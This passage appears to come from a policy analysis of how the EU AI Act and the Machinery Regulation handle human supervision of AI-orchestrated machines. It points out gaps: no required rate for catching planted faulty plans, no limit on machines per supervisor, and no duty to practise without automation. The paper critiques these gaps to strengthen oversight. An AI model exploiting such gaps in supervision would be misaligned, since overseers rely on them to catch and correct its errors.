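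Neither law sets a minimum share of faulty plans that a supervisor must catch. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that regulations cannot work well without precise ways to measure when people rely on AI too much. The share of planted faults that supervisors catch would be one such measure. An assessor could test a city's own supervisors this way before the city deployed an orchestrator, and the results would also provide evidence for the public review that Green proposes.

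The Machinery Regulation requires a "complete and accurate view" of each machine but sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise. A supervisor with twelve machines has to divide her attention among them. The alerts could direct her to the right one, but only for dangers that the software recognises. The powers that the regulation requires her to have concern the safety of each machine, not the purpose of the search, so a manufacturer could comply fully without giving her any way to move the nursing home up the queue.

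The laws do least about dependence on automation. The AI Act requires supervisors to be competent, and a strict regulator might read this to include being able to work without the system, but neither law expressly requires crews to practise this. The rule that a machine must not operate without an active supervisory function requires only that the function be switched on, so a supervisor looking at her phone, as the Uber operator was, would not breach it.
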